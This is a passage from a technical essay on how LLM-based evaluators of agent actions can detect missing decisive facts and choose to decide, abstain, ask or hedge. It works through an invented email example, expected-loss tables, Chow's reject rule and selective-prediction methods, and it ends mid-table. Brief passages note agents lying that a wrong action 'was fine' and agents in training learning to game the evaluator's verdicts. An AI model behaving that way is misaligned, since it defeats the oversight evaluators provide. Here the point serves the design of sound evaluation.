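Some of these mistakes may be defensible. Xu asked two people to relabel 20 of the claims, and they agreed on only ten. Each thought a few claims should stay marked as conflicting, but they chose entirely different ones.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other means that it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

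The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that required action and held back in 59.1% of those that required restraint. When the change was a missing detail in the request, scores on the pairs ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back. Models were also no more cautious when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report.

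These agents were not evaluators, but developers often build evaluators from the same models. Some problems became visible only while the agent was working, for example when two sources disagreed. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had seen the problem in the result of one of its own steps and went ahead anyway. A warning sign in the record may therefore not be enough.

### What models miss in moral cases

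On AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, commenters can give the verdict "INFO" when they need more information to judge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gave 2,939 posts from the forum to four models.

One study compared several ways of asking models for a verdict on a sample of 100 posts. When the prompt requested a verdict and an explanation in a set format, the models gave no verdict in 0.2% of cases under one version and 2.0% under another. When the models received only the post, with no instructions, they gave no verdict in 21.0% of cases. That figure overstates how often they asked for facts, because it also counts replies that offered advice without blaming anyone. The lower figures are more relevant to an evaluator, since its instructions always request a verdict.

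Counting INFO responses among the forum's human comments could also show how often people ask before they judge. These comments usually include a question, so they might also supply entries for a list of decisive facts.

A model that rarely asks for more information might still recognise what is missing when prompted. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked six models and a group of lay people to name the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, reach a conclusion and say what further information could matter. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs.

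The first experiment used 12 stories from published research, where stories tend to mention only what matters. Four models did better than the lay people at picking out relevant features, and four did better at identifying further information. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new stories that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three models now did worse than the lay people at picking out relevant features. The weakest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated score implies that assessors would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. At identifying further information, only Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better than the lay people.

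The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each story but only the first answer from each model. The models are also old by now. But an agent's record looks much more like the second set of stories than the first, since the one line that reveals who Daniel is may sit among months of newsletters and delivery notices. A test on tidy stories would probably make an evaluator look better than it is.

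An evaluator that finds the relevant fact must also base its verdict on it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs, each leading to a dilemma. In one, an agent at a financial company has to decide whether to tell a customer what the data policy says or only send a link to it. The researchers reworded each dilemma in five ways without changing anything morally important. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

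They also added facts that settled each dilemma, first one way and then the other. In one version, the legal team reports errors in the company's internal documents and the customer prefers to read the policy online, so the agent should send the link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes still chose to answer directly, and it was right in only about 72% of the settled versions of this dilemma. GPT-5.4 was right in all of them, even though its choices on the unsettled versions were unstable. A model can therefore be erratic when a fact is missing and reliable once it has the fact, or the reverse, so a developer needs to test it both with and without the fact.

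### Checking sufficiency before the verdict

One remedy is to ask whether the record is sufficient before asking for a verdict. The developer gives a model the record and the questions from the list, such as "Is Daniel her husband or her manager?", without mentioning verdicts. For each question, the model must quote the passage that answers it or write "not in the record".

The best argument for a separate check comes from Xu, who went back to the claims whose evidence conflicted. In a fresh conversation, Xu gave each model only the claim and the evidence and asked whether the evidence pointed both ways, with a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where they had been correct to pick a side, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases. The models could evidently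 recognise most of the conflicts they had missed in their verdicts, but those conflicts had not changed the verdicts. Xu excluded the other two models from this finding because they often failed to recognise conflicts they had reported earlier.

Requiring a quotation also lets ordinary software check whether the quoted words appear in the record, which would expose a husband the model had made up. If the questions are supplied, the model doesn't have to separate what matters from irrelevant detail, which several models did badly in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment.

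A model may disregard what it found if it does the check and then reaches its own verdict, though this saves effort. Xu tested a similar approach by having four models list the evidence for and against a claim, then judge the claim with the list in view. Three of the models picked a side less often on conflicting evidence, but the four still did so in 18% to 39% of cases. In two thirds of GPT-5.6 Terra's remaining mistakes, its own list contained evidence for the other side. With this procedure, Terra made 17 fewer mistakes on conflicting evidence, but it also became too cautious, wrongly reporting a conflict for 11 more claims whose evidence pointed only one way.

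A general instruction to withhold judgment is even less dependable. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, told models to say when information was insufficient, ask for it and withhold any conclusion until they had it. All three tasks were impossible as written; one asked the model to find the fault in an experiment that the user never described. If a model asked for more information, the user replied that there was none and told it to continue. The 7-billion-parameter model still withheld a conclusion in 11 of 15 attempts, the 14-billion model in none, and the 32-billion model in five. This was a very small test of an older family of models, but it shows that the instruction can fail completely and that a larger model may not follow it better.

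Letting software act on the result is safer, because the software can stop the evaluator from returning a plain "acceptable" while a decisive question remains open. But this can also lead to needless objections. When Xu gave a separate model the power to veto the panel's verdicts, that model objected to 13 of the 28 mistakes on conflicting evidence, but also to 21 of 100 claims whose evidence pointed only one way.

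The check has two further limits. It misses any gap that nobody put on the list, and if the list is long, it finds a gap in almost every record. An evaluator that stopped at every gap would therefore hardly ever give a verdict.

### Deleting a necessary fact

A developer can use the deletion test to find out whether an evaluator notices missing facts. The developer removes a decisive fact from a record and checks whether the evaluator still gives the same verdict.

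Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, used this kind of test to study "guilty bias", the tendency of models that predict legal judgments to find people guilty without sufficient grounds. They took 270 Chinese criminal cases and wrote four versions of each. The first kept all the facts, and the second left out only inessential ones. The third withheld facts needed to establish the charge, and the fourth contained the accusation with no supporting facts. The model should find the charge established only in the first two versions.

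Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, found the charge established in 85% of the insufficient versions from one source and 63% of those from another. The version without the inessential facts is an important control because an evaluator might otherwise pass the test by noticing that a record is short, even though short records are often complete enough.

Training did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on thousands of matched pairs of cases. In each pair, one case had a decisive fact altered so that the charge no longer held. The model then got nearly all new pairs of the same kind right, but it found guilt in 94% and 97% of the versions with insufficient facts, which was worse than before. It had apparently learned to spot the alterations rather than judge whether the facts were sufficient. Wang and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the model's weights while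 protecting its correct guilty verdicts, lowered the figures to 46% and 50%, but the model then rejected about 14% of well-supported charges. A developer who trains an evaluator on deleted facts should therefore test it on gaps made in a different way.

For the email, the test might start with a record that includes a current contact card listing Daniel as the woman's husband. With that record, the evaluator passes the message. The developer then removes the card and runs the evaluator again. As a control, the developer restores the card, removes something irrelevant, such as a newsletter, and repeats the run. The evaluator should change its answer when the card is missing but not when the newsletter is. The developer has to remove every trace of the marriage along with the card, because a reply from Daniel that ends "see you at home, love" would still reveal the relationship.

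The right answer is less obvious once the card with the decisive fact is removed. In a criminal court, doubt must benefit the accused, while for an email the developer has to choose a rule. But if paired labelling has shown that people reverse their verdict when "husband" becomes "manager", the evaluator has no basis for a plain "acceptable" without the card. The scoring can follow Liu and colleagues, giving credit only when the evaluator returns the right verdict with the fact and withholds a plain one without it.

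The deletion test needs records that contain the fact, so it is a way to examine an evaluator in advance. It cannot show whether a gap in a new record matters.

### Completing the record in several ways

The completion test works on a record that already has a gap. The developer fills the gap with each plausible answer in turn and asks for a verdict each time. In terms of the formula J(x, C), the missing fact is decisive for this evaluator if adding two plausible answers, f and g, to the context C gives different verdicts:

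J(x, C + f) ≠ J(x, C + g)

The developer takes a possible answer about Daniel from the list, adds it to the record as one sentence, such as "Daniel is her manager", and runs the evaluator ten times. The table gives invented results for the message as the agent sent it and for a shorter one that mentions only the date.

| What the record adds about Daniel | Full message: "acceptable" | Date only: "acceptable" |
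|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| He is her husband | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| He is her husband, in other words | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| He is her brother | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| He is her manager | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| He is her manager, in other words | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With no added context, the evaluator passes the full message nine times out of ten and appears quite confident. In the completions, changing "husband" to "manager" changes nine verdicts out of ten, while rewording changes only one. The verdict therefore depends on who the evaluator assumes Daniel is, so it should not give an unqualified verdict on the full message.

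The shorter message passes whoever Daniel is. The relationship is missing there too, so a sufficiency check would flag it, but the evaluator can ignore the gap. The main advantage of the completion test is that it separates the few gaps that matter from the many that do not. It also shows which answers would lead to different verdicts, which helps a developer who wants to train a model to ask the most informative question.

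The reworded rows are necessary because verdicts also change when no important fact has changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to a post changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the models did. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The added sentences should therefore be as alike as possible, and flips should count only if they are clearly more frequent than those caused by rewording.

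The developer also has to decide which answers are plausible. If one of them is that Daniel is blackmailing her, almost any verdict will flip, and the evaluator would pass almost nothing. If a model proposes the answers, it may offer only variations on the story it already rates as likely, such as that Daniel is her husband, fiancé or boyfriend. Answers that people have written and tested in advance are safer.

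A more serious problem is that the test uses the evaluator's own judgment. If the evaluator would also pass the message to a manager, no verdict changes and the missing fact looks unimportant. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal to follow the settling facts in the financial dilemma shows that this can happen. Sauter and Schirmer found that models and people respond most strongly to different facts, which points to the same danger. Before relying on the test, the developer should check that the evaluator's verdicts change where people's do, using cases where people have judged each answer.

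Facts can also interact, as when the effect of "manager" depends on whether the woman asked the agent to tell him. If five open questions have three possible answers each, varying one at a time takes 15 completions, but covering every combination takes 243. A reasonable compromise is to vary each fact alone, then combine the few that seem most likely to interact, starting with the relationship and her instructions.

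Testing even one question thoroughly can take 80 calls to the model: four possible relationships, each in two wordings with ten runs. That is far too many for an email that is waiting to go out, but the developer can do much of this work beforehand. If completions show that the relationship regularly flips verdicts on emails with medical details, the developer can mark it as decisive for all such emails. When a new one arrives, the evaluator needs to run only the sufficiency check, and the developer can save live completions for unusual or high-stakes actions.

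## Choosing whether to decide, abstain, ask or hedge

An evaluator that detects missing information about who Daniel is can decide anyway, abstain and pass the case to a reviewer, ask someone for the missing fact, or hedge by reporting a probability. A builder can compare the first three options by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible outcome's loss times its probability. Hedging needs separate treatment because it leaves the decision to someone else.

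### The cost of each choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of emails with a record like this one were wrong to send. The builder assigns a penalty of 10 to a false clearance, because a manager who has learned of a diagnosis can't unlearn it. A false condemnation gets a penalty of 4, because it only delays news that a husband should have had. Review by someone who knows the facts gets a penalty of 1.5, for the reviewer's time, the delay, and the fact that one more person reads about the woman's hospital visit. A correct verdict gets no penalty.

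| Choice | Cost if the message was acceptable (probability 0.7) | Cost if it was wrong (probability 0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Condemn | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Send for review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Sending the message for review has the lowest expected loss. If no reviewer were available, condemning the message would be slightly better than clearing it, even though it is probably acceptable, because a false clearance is two and a half times as bad as a false condemnation.

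The same comparison works for any probability p that the message was wrong. Clearing costs 10p, condemning costs 4(1 − p), and review always costs 1.5. Review is cheaper than clearing when 10p > 1.5, so when p is above 0.15. It is cheaper than condemning when 4(1 − p) > 1.5, so when p is below 0.625. Review is therefore the best of the three between 0.15 and 0.625. If a false clearance costs a, a false condemnation b and review r, the range is

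r/a < p < 1 − r/b

The range shrinks as review gets more expensive, and it disappears when r reaches ab/(a + b), which is about 2.86 here.

A builder needs only rough ratios between the losses from each outcome, not an exact figure for a breach of privacy. At a probability of 0.3, review remains the best choice as long as the loss from a false clearance is more than 5 and the loss from a false condemnation is more than about 2.14. The builder therefore doesn't need to decide whether the loss from a false clearance is 8 or 15.

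It matters much more whether the reviewer knows the facts. A reviewer who gets one case in ten wrong, whether the message was acceptable or not, raises the expected loss by 0.1 × (3.0 + 2.8) = 0.58 to 2.08, which is still lower than deciding without review. A reviewer who sees only the record can do no better than condemn, so the total is 1.5 + 2.8 = 4.3, which is higher than for either verdict without review. Review also helps little if the 30% reflects a disagreement over values, because the reviewer can only add one more opinion.

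### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this comparison in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other business documents. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 sequel. The machine could name the character or "reject" it, which is equivalent to the evaluator abstaining. Chow gave every possible mistake its own weight, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Rejecting a character counted as worse than reading it correctly but better than misreading it. The best machine calculates the expected loss of each possible decision, including rejection, and picks the decision with the smallest loss.

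The 1970 paper gives a simpler rule for when all mistakes cost the same. The machine should reject an observation v when

max P(i | v) < 1 − t, where t = (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c)

Here P(i | v) is the probability of character i given the observation v, and W_e, W_r and W_c are the losses from an error, a rejection and a correct reading. For an evaluator, v is the record and i is either "acceptable" or "wrong". If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 10 and review has a loss of 1.5, t is 0.15, and the evaluator should abstain unless it is at least 85% sure. If both mistakes have a loss of 4, t is 0.375, and it only needs to be 62.5% sure.

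Daniel's case combines the two, since the evaluator should require 85% confidence to clear the message but only 62.5% to condemn it. If a developer sets a single confidence cutoff for both verdicts, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

Chow also showed that, at the margin, abstaining lowers the error rate by t times the rise in the rejection rate. If t is 0.15, the last 100 cases sent for review include about 15 that the evaluator would have judged wrongly and 85 that it would have judged correctly. The first abstentions prevent the most mistakes, so each further reduction of the same size requires more abstentions.

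One of Chow's examples closely resembles the problem with Daniel. In it, two equally common classes of pattern partly overlap. Every pattern in the overlap is twice as likely to belong to the first class as to the second, and nothing else distinguishes the two. The machine can assign the whole overlap to the first class and be wrong on one eighth of all patterns, or it can reject the whole overlap, which is three eighths of all patterns, and never be wrong. It cannot reject only the patterns it would misread. The same is true of emails with identical records, so the reviewer has to see the husbands along with the managers.

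A builder worried about reviewers' workload can calculate an upper limit on it. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) shows that, with two classes, the share of cases on which an evaluator abstains cannot exceed its error rate when it decides every case, divided by one minus the confidence cutoff. An evaluator that would be wrong 6% of the time if it had to decide every case, and that abstains below 85% confidence, sends at most 0.06 / 0.15 = 40% of cases for review. If that is still too many, the builder can raise the penalty for review in the calculation until reviewers can handle the load. At a penalty of 2.5, the range for review narrows to between 0.25 and 0.375, which still includes Daniel's email. The next section covers how to set such thresholds from data.

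Both the rule and the limit assume that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports advantages on remote-sensing images. Later research still starts from Chow's cost model. For example, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* presents two algorithms for learning the right measure of uncertainty from data.

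An evaluator that has assumed, without saying so, that Daniel is the husband may report a 5% chance that the message was wrong. It would then clear the message at an apparent expected loss of 0.5, when the real expected loss is 3.0. The 30% probability should therefore come from counting how reviewed cases turned out, rather than from the model's own confidence.

### What an answer is worth

Asking has a downside too, even if only a short delay, so the builder needs to know how much an answer would improve the decision. Decision theorists call this the value of information. The second part of Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* covers problems in which the cost of gathering information can be added to the consequences of the final decision. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing information value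 theory in 1966, and describes the value as the expected gain from the better decisions that new information makes possible.

For an evaluator, the value of an answer x is the lowest expected cost without it, minus the average of the lowest expected costs with it:

V = min E[cost of d] − E_x[ min E[cost of d | x] ]

Each minimum is over the possible decisions d, which here are to clear or to condemn. The evaluator should ask only if V is greater than the burden of asking and asking is better than the other ways of finding out.

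Howard found an upper limit on the value of information by imagining a clairvoyant. A company bidding for a contract, for example, doesn't know the lowest bid its rivals will make. No real source of information about that bid can be worth more than the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal it. Gross's *Value of Information* likewise defines perfect information as coming from an expert who is always correct.

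Knowing for certain whether the message to Daniel was wrong would reduce the expected loss from 2.8, the loss from condemning it, to zero, so the information is worth 2.8. Review provides it at a loss of 1.5. If someone will answer truthfully and asking them adds a loss of only 0.5, asking is the best choice.

With that penalty for asking, a question that gets a truthful answer is worthwhile at probabilities from 0.05 to 0.875, a wider range than for review. Below 0.05, clearing has a lower expected loss than asking. At 0.04, for example, even perfect information would reduce the expected loss by only 0.4, less than the penalty for asking.

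A fact has no value if no answer would change the decision, as with the relationship when the agent sends Daniel only the date.

### When the answer may be false

Suppose the evaluator asks the agent whether the message was all right. Every agent that acted properly replies "it was fine". Half of those that acted wrongly admit it, and the other half also reply "it was fine".

Out of 100 such cases, 70 messages were acceptable and 30 were wrong. The evaluator receives 15 admissions, which it can condemn without review, and 85 replies of "it was fine", of which 15 are false. A message that gets this reply therefore has a 15/85 chance of being wrong, or about 0.18. That is lower than the original 0.3 but still above 0.15, so these cases need review.

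| Procedure | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| Ask, then clear every "fine" | 0.5 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Ask, then review every "fine" | 0.5 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.775 |
| Review without asking | 1.5 |

Only the honesty of the answers has changed since the earlier calculation, but the evaluator should now skip the question and send the case straight to review. Asking would still save some work, because the 15 admissions do not need a reviewer, but it would save only 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 per case, less than half the loss from asking.

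Asking can still be worthwhile if some wrongdoers lie. If a share q of them do, asking and then believing every "fine" has an expected loss of 0.5 + 3q, which is less than 1.5 as long as q is below one third. The builder therefore needs a rough, up-to-date estimate of q. If the evaluator's verdicts serve as rewards in training and "it was fine" reliably gets a good verdict, training may increase q. Asking somebody with less reason to lie may be better, and a later section discusses whom to ask.

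### When the probability is unknown

A builder who has reviewed only a few similar emails may not be able to say that 30% of them were wrong. Suppose the builder can only put the probability between 10% and 60%. One approach is to compare the worst that can happen with each choice.

| Choice | Cost if p is 0.1 | Cost if p is 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Condemn | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
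| Send for review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Review has the best worst case. If no reviewer is available, condemning does.

The builder can instead weight each possible value of p and take the average. Because the costs are linear in p, only its average matters. If the builder considers every value in the range equally likely, the average is 0.35, and clearing costs 3.5, condemning 2.6 and review 1.5. Review is the best choice under both methods.

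The worst-case method and averaging give different answers if review has a loss of 3.0. The worst-case method still picks review, since 3.0 is less than 3.6, while averaging picks condemnation at 2.6. Because 3.0 is above the limit of 2.86, either clearing or condemning would have a lower expected loss than review, whatever the true probability is. The worst-case method picks review only because the builder doesn't know which of the two has the lower loss.

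The main argument for the worst-case method is that averaging requires weights for which the builder has no evidence. Treating every value between 0.1 and 0.6 as equally likely is itself a guess. Because the evaluator treats every email with this record the same way, the losses from a bad guess don't even out over many cases. If the true figure is 0.6 and the evaluator clears them all, it loses 6.0 on each one. The probability may also change in response to the evaluator. An agent that earns rewards for such messages will probably send more of them, including to managers, which could push p towards the bad end of the range.

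The worst-case method, however, relies entirely on the ends of the range, which are usually what the builder knows least about. Suppose review has a loss of 3.8. With a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for p, the method selects condemnation, whose worst-case loss is 3.6. If the builder extends the range to include zero, that loss rises to 4.0 and the method selects review instead. The possibility that every message is acceptable therefore changes the choice, however unlikely it is. If no reviewer is available, the method selects condemnation even when nearly all the evidence suggests that p is close to 0.1.

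There is also the technical objection that random verdicts can have a better worst case than review. When review has a loss of 3.0, the evaluator could condemn five sevenths of the messages at random and clear the rest, for an average loss of about 2.86 whatever p is. But two people with identical records could then get different verdicts by chance, which would be hard to justify to either of them.

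Worst cases seem the better guide when the agent can learn from the verdicts or when a mistake cannot be undone. Averaging is more sensible for routine cases with a stable mix of recipients. In either situation, the builder should try to narrow the range, and reviewing cases helps do that while also settling them. If the first 100 messages reviewed are a representative sample and only five are wrong, the true share of wrong messages is very probably below 0.15, and the evaluator can start to clear such messages without review.

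### What a hedged verdict is worth

A hedged verdict, such as "30% likely to be wrong", has no row in the cost tables because it only reports a judgment, and a person or system still has to send the email or block it.

A good argument for reporting the probability is that a classifier throws away information when it reduces a probability to a single answer, as Lall (2011) points out in *Classification*. Telling a patient that they do not have cancer is less informative than telling them they have a 20.8% chance of it. But the extra information is useful only if the recipient can act on it.

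Suppose the evaluator reports 30% to a program that sends every email not marked "wrong". The program sends the email, so the hedged verdict leads to a loss of 3.0, the same as clearing the email. If the program instead blocks every email not marked "acceptable", the hedge leads to a loss of 2.8, the same as condemning it. A developer who lets an evaluator report probabilities without changing the software that receives them has in effect picked one of these rules, possibly without noticing.

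A hedged verdict is much more useful to the woman herself. She knows who Daniel is, so if she reads in the report that the verdict depends on this, she can review the case and settle it in seconds.

A recipient who knows nothing more about Daniel may still weigh the possible errors differently. In an office where everyone already knows about the appointment, a false clearance might have a harm of only 2, so a 30% chance of one has an expected harm of 0.6 and the office should let the message through. A clinic with strict duties of confidentiality should not let it through, because a false clearance there would be more harmful. Both can use the same probability, whereas a plain verdict would already reflect how harmful the evaluator considers each error.

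The recipient of a judgment may also have options that the evaluator lacks. For example, an email program may be able to remove the reason for the appointment and send only the date, instead of sending the full message or blocking it. If the shorter message has a loss of 0.5 whoever Daniel is, because he may have to ask her for the rest, it is better than review, which has a loss of 1.5.

An evaluator can also avoid commitment by giving a probability. If it answers "30%" to everything, it is never plainly wrong about any one case. Scoring rules for probabilities, covered in a later section, can expose this.

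### Conditions that favour each choice

| Choice | When it tends to be best | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The action is very probably acceptable, or a false clearance does little harm | The chance that it was wrong is below 0.15 and no cheaper source than review is available |
| Condemn | The action is very probably wrong, or a false condemnation does little harm | The chance is above 0.625 and no cheaper source than review is available |
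| Abstain | The probability is in between, and the reviewer knows the missing fact | The chance is between 0.15 and 0.625, and review costs 1.5 |
| Ask | Someone can answer cheaply and is unlikely to lie | The chance is 0.3, the question costs 0.5, and fewer than a third of wrongdoers lie |
| Hedge | The recipient knows more, has different costs or has other options | The woman reads the report herself, or the email program can send only the date |

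## Abstaining and handing the case on

An evaluator that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so and someone to take the case. Researchers have worked out the rule in detail and can prove guarantees about it. They have paid less attention to who takes the case, but abstaining on the email to Daniel helps only if that person can find out who Daniel is.

### Trading coverage against error

Selective prediction is the standard method. The evaluator gives each verdict a confidence score c(x), the builder picks a threshold τ, and the evaluator abstains whenever the score is below τ. Two quantities describe the result:

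coverage = P(c(x) ≥ τ)

error = P(ŷ ≠ y | c(x) ≥ τ)

Here ŷ is the evaluator's verdict and y is the right one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 emails.

| Threshold | Emails decided | Coverage | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 40% | 16 | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 60% | 46 | 7.7% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 80% | 96 | 12.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 166 | 16.6% |

The builder can plot error against coverage and choose a point on the curve. Chow's rule sets the threshold for abstaining by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a review, while selective prediction usually starts from the error rate the builder will tolerate.

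The curve slopes only if the evaluator's confidence differs between right and wrong verdicts. It is flat for emails whose records match Daniel's, because the evaluator is equally confident about all of them.

### Trust or Escalate

A builder who wants at most 8% error might choose the threshold of 0.8 from the table. But 46 mistakes in 600 is only a sample, and the true rate could be higher. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, published a method that allows for this. Their judges compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and the method guarantees how often people will agree with the pick:

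P(f(x) = y_human | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here f(x) is the judge's choice, y_human is the choice of most human annotators, λ is the threshold, and α is the rate of disagreement the builder will accept. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because the sample of labelled cases may by chance be unrepresentative.

The method first needs a good confidence score. Models overestimate how often people will agree with them, so Jung and colleagues simulate several annotators. They show the judge a few choices that one annotator made earlier, ask it about the new case, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. The confidence score is the highest average probability that any answer receives:

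c(x) = max_y (1/N) Σ_j p(y | x, examples from annotator j)

Using five simulated annotators reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095 on one dataset. The gap still fell to 0.113 when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with coin tosses, so most of the improvement did not depend on imitating real people.

The builder then needs a set of cases that people have labelled; Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. Starting from the strictest threshold, the method counts the disagreements among the accepted cases and calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with that count. It loosens the threshold step by step and stops before this upper bound exceeds α. For example, with α and δ both at 10%, five disagreements in 100 accepted cases pass but six do not, because a judge with a true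 disagreement rate of 10% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time, more than the 10% that δ allows.

In the last part, escalation, a cheap model judges the case first and passes it to a stronger one if its confidence is below its own threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system abstains.

On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the full system judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every case. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without allowing for chance, it judged 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. The guarantee therefore reduced the share of cases judged by only two percentage points.

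The savings depend on the settings. At a target of 85% on chatbot conversations, the system with five simulated annotators covered 63.2% of cases but cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case. With only one, it covered 60.9% and cost about a third less than GPT-4. At a target of 80%, it covered 77.6% for about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. These models are old now, but the method works with any judge.

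### Later methods

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces the simulated annotators with two calls to the judge, with the two answers in opposite orders. Averaging the probabilities from both calls gives a judge low confidence if it merely favors whichever answer comes first. With a 10% error limit on a benchmark of chatbot answers, coverage ranged from 24.6% of cases for the smallest judge to 54.3% for the largest. Without abstaining, the judges erred in 22% to 27% of cases. The method uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn any confidence score into a statistical guarantee. Its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, whereas the one in *Trust or Escalate* holds for most individual samples.

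Other work covers more tasks. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) presents a judge that returns both answers when it is unsure and leaves the choice to people. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantees from pairs to longer lists of candidates.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closest to an evaluator's job because its judge gives a verdict on one answer at a time. If the judge is unsure whether a factual answer is correct, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. With a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of answers that one judge gave a verdict on from 7% to 82% on a set of factual questions. In 14% to 29% of cases, however, the search results made the judge less certain.

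This method can add a missing fact to the record, unlike escalation to a stronger model. A web search will not reveal who Daniel is, but a search of the woman's contacts might.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is about agreement with people who read the same prompt and answers as the judge. Suppose a builder applies the method to 100 emails like Daniel's, 30 of which were wrong to send, and the annotators see only the record. Most annotators assume Daniel is someone harmless and call every message acceptable, and the evaluator does the same. The guarantee holds because the evaluator agrees with the majority on all 100 emails, even though it is wrong about 30 of them.

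Simulating annotators does not help reveal a missing fact when people all make the same assumption about it, because they then do not disagree. Jung and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less on the cases their system abstained on (81.5%) than on the cases it judged (90.2%). That is a good sign for a method meant to detect disputed cases, but it does not show that the method detects missing facts.

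If the builder takes the labels from people who know the fact, the calibration will count the 30 bad messages as mistakes. That may still not protect the people in these emails, because the error limit applies to the average over all accepted cases. If emails like Daniel's make up a tenth of accepted cases and the evaluator misjudges 30% of them, total error stays within 10% as long as it misjudges less than 7.8% of the rest. A safer design runs the sufficiency check first, sends cases where a decisive fact is unknown elsewhere, and applies the threshold only to the remainder.

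The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. In one test of departures from this assumption, Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, and the target still held more than 90% of the time. An agent in training is a harder test, since it may learn to produce whatever the evaluator confidently passes. Badshah and colleagues say such strategic behaviour could weaken their own guarantee.

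### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do any better. Learning to defer addresses this by training the evaluator together with a rejector, which decides whether the evaluator or the reviewer should judge each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train both from a sample of the reviewer's past decisions. It also notes that the reviewer may have information the evaluator lacks, in which case the hard part is deciding when to defer without seeing that information.

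Most such methods assume one fixed expert, which suits a hospital with a single radiologist better than an email service whose users each know different people. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, trained a system to adapt to a new expert from a small set of examples. A service could use something similar to learn which cases each reviewer judges reliably, although a new user will have few past decisions to learn from.

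An experiment with wildlife photographs shows why the reviewer's information matters. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether there was an animal in photographs that a model had deferred on. Without seeing the model's answer, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. They saw the same photograph as the model, and mostly the same things made it difficult for both.

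A builder can test whether a reviewer knows more than what is in the record. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) observe that if two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can tell which one is ill, the doctor must have information that is not in the X-ray. Identical X-rays are rare, so their test groups cases that no model in a chosen class can tell apart, and checks whether the expert's judgment still predicts the outcome within each group. In a study of collapsed lungs, human judgment improved on the models for nearly 30% of patients, even though the doctors were not better than the models on average.

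To test whether a reviewer knows more than the record shows, the builder of an evaluator can collect past emails with matching records and find out who each recipient was. A reviewer who clears 90% of the emails to husbands and 20% of those to managers knows something useful. If the reviewer clears 80% of both, they are guessing from the record, and the review only adds to the cost.

### Who should receive the case

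The right recipient depends on the cause of the doubt.

| Cause of the doubt | Who should receive the case |
|---|---|
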